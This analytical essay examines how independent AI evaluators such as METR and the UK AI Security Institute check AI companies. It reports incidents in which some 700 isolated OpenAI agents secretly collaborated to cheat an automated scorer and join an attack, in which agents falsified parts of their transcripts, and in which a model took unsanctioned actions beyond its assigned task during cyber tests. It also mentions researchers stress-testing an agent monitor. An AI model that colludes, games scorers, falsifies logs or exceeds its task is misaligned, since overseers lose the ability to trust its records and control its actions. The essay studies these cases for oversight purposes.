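METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. The agents worked together to find ways to cheat the automated scorer, which led to the attack.

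The investigators published a lot about how they had worked, including the dates of their visits, the period they covered, the seven questions they tried to answer, their data sources and the reasons their results might be wrong. They disclosed that METR took no money from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. They also admitted that they had given much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable, because nobody could have read more than a thousand extremely long transcripts in the time available.

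Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, though only on a small scale. Anyone who checks an AI company by reading its logs has to consider that agents may have falsified them. METR argued in October that companies should protect the tools that record agents' actions as carefully as other critical security systems.

Return visits improved the study. OpenAI and METR had planned a single two-day visit. The investigators then raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data and pointed out that it was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a fuller set of transcripts. On the third visit, they learned that a term they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects was an agent's name. If they had published after the first visit, they might well have printed the mistake.

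They did not publish their prompts or code, as Cotra has acknowledged. This is a serious gap because the study used AI to sort tens of thousands of messages, and a different prompt might have changed the results. METR reported that its classifier was especially bad at telling two kinds of cheating apart, so METR combined them in one of its charts. With the prompts and a sample of messages, outsiders could have looked for other weaknesses like this.

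OpenAI's restrictions account for some of the other gaps. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one. METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with special brackets. OpenAI also removed some figures, such as those on transcript length. METR said it had noted every redaction important to its conclusions.

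Several matters were outside the scope of METR's study, including earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI's plans for preventing a repeat. OpenAI wrote its own report, which the investigators did not see before publication and did not try to confirm, so the study is not proof that OpenAI's account is accurate.

After comments from OpenAI, METR made corrections and changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone. METR knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. It admits that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its substantive claims.

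METR published another study of OpenAI in October. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee had spent three weeks stress-testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this. An evaluator could check the repairs by repeating the attacks in private.

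### How independent is METR?

In September Dario Amodei called for every frontier AI company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the idea without waiting for its rivals.

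In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that some of those employees work in the same shared research centre as METR. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

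Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank supervisor's authority. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor for asking awkward questions, whereas Anthropic chose to give METR access and can end it. It is harder to tell how much the social ties between them matter. METR criticised the evidence in Anthropic's February report, found it plausible that the company had crossed one of its own thresholds, and drew attention to how much Anthropic had redacted. An evaluator controlled by Anthropic would be unlikely to do this. But readers can see only the criticisms METR published, and METR has said that its relationships with companies affect which redactions it contests.

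Jobs are another source of pressure on evaluators, because AI companies want to hire people with the same skills. During the November assessment, METR disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a role with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Disclosure and a second reviewer are reasonable precautions, and a ban on job talks during an assessment would be simple to add.

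Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) describes what the company looks for in an evaluator. Evaluators need expertise, including an understanding of how tests can go wrong. They also need independence, which Anthropic defines as holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. Anthropic says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

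Under the new arrangement, six METR employees have Anthropic equipment, a workspace in its offices and access to its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, but Anthropic can require it to redact some sensitive findings. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, along with access.

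Working this closely with a company makes some operational dependence hard to avoid. METR cannot do the job without the company's offices, data and models. More evaluators would help, because a company that shut one out would still be checked by the others, and the evaluators could disagree with each other in public.

In October, METR published an approach to risk assessment under which it keeps the right to tell readers whether a company has redacted anything, and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. This is stricter than the rule in the pilot, when METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant. Companies can still redact material, but they can't pass off a heavily cut report as complete.

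The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has a standard with a similar purpose, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. Common terms give evaluators more bargaining power. If only METR insisted on disclosing redactions, a company could hire a less demanding evaluator. That would be harder, and more embarrassing, if every respected evaluator insisted on the same thing.

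Companies also have legitimate worries about giving outsiders access. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public AI models and had later probed its computer systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but evaluators who want deep access need strong security.

### Employees who talk to evaluators

Interviews are valuable only if employees can speak freely, and a dispute at OpenAI has raised doubts about whether they can. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

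The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that the company had told him the problem was how he did it. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

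The public can't tell who was right without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI's rules allowed. A company can have good reason to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, even if the recipient is an evaluator it has invited in. But whoever was right, other employees who aren't sure what they may tell METR are safest telling it very little. METR would then learn less without knowing what it had missed.

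A written agreement could prevent much of this uncertainty. Before an assessment begins, the company and the evaluator could list what staff may share and how, and the company could promise not to punish anyone who follows it. SB 53 protects employees who report violations to California's attorney general, but that protection is not an obvious substitute, since METR is a private organisation and most of what it needs to hear isn't a report of a violation.

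### Government institutes

A government institute doesn't depend on AI companies for its existence, but it may still need their goodwill to get access. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release under voluntary arrangements. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model. In a written answer to Parliament on December 3, a minister said the institute was on good terms with Anthropic and other developers and was still testing the most capable models before release (Reed and Elmore, *USA*, 2026). The answer doesn't specify which models the institute tested or whether any company had refused.

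On August 4, the institute disclosed a failure in its own testing, publishing a report on an evaluation in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its assigned task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had given the model internet access, which was standard in its cyber tests at the time, and that the safeguards Anthropic uses on its general-release models were off. The model took unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs. The institute has since stopped allowing internet access as standard.

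In October, Anthropic published its own analysis alongside another independent report. Anthropic wrote that the model's actions had affected real people and organisations, while the institute, according to Bot Mutiny, said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm. Both statements could be true, since a model can affect someone without harming them. Because each organisation published its own account, readers can compare the two and ask about the differences.
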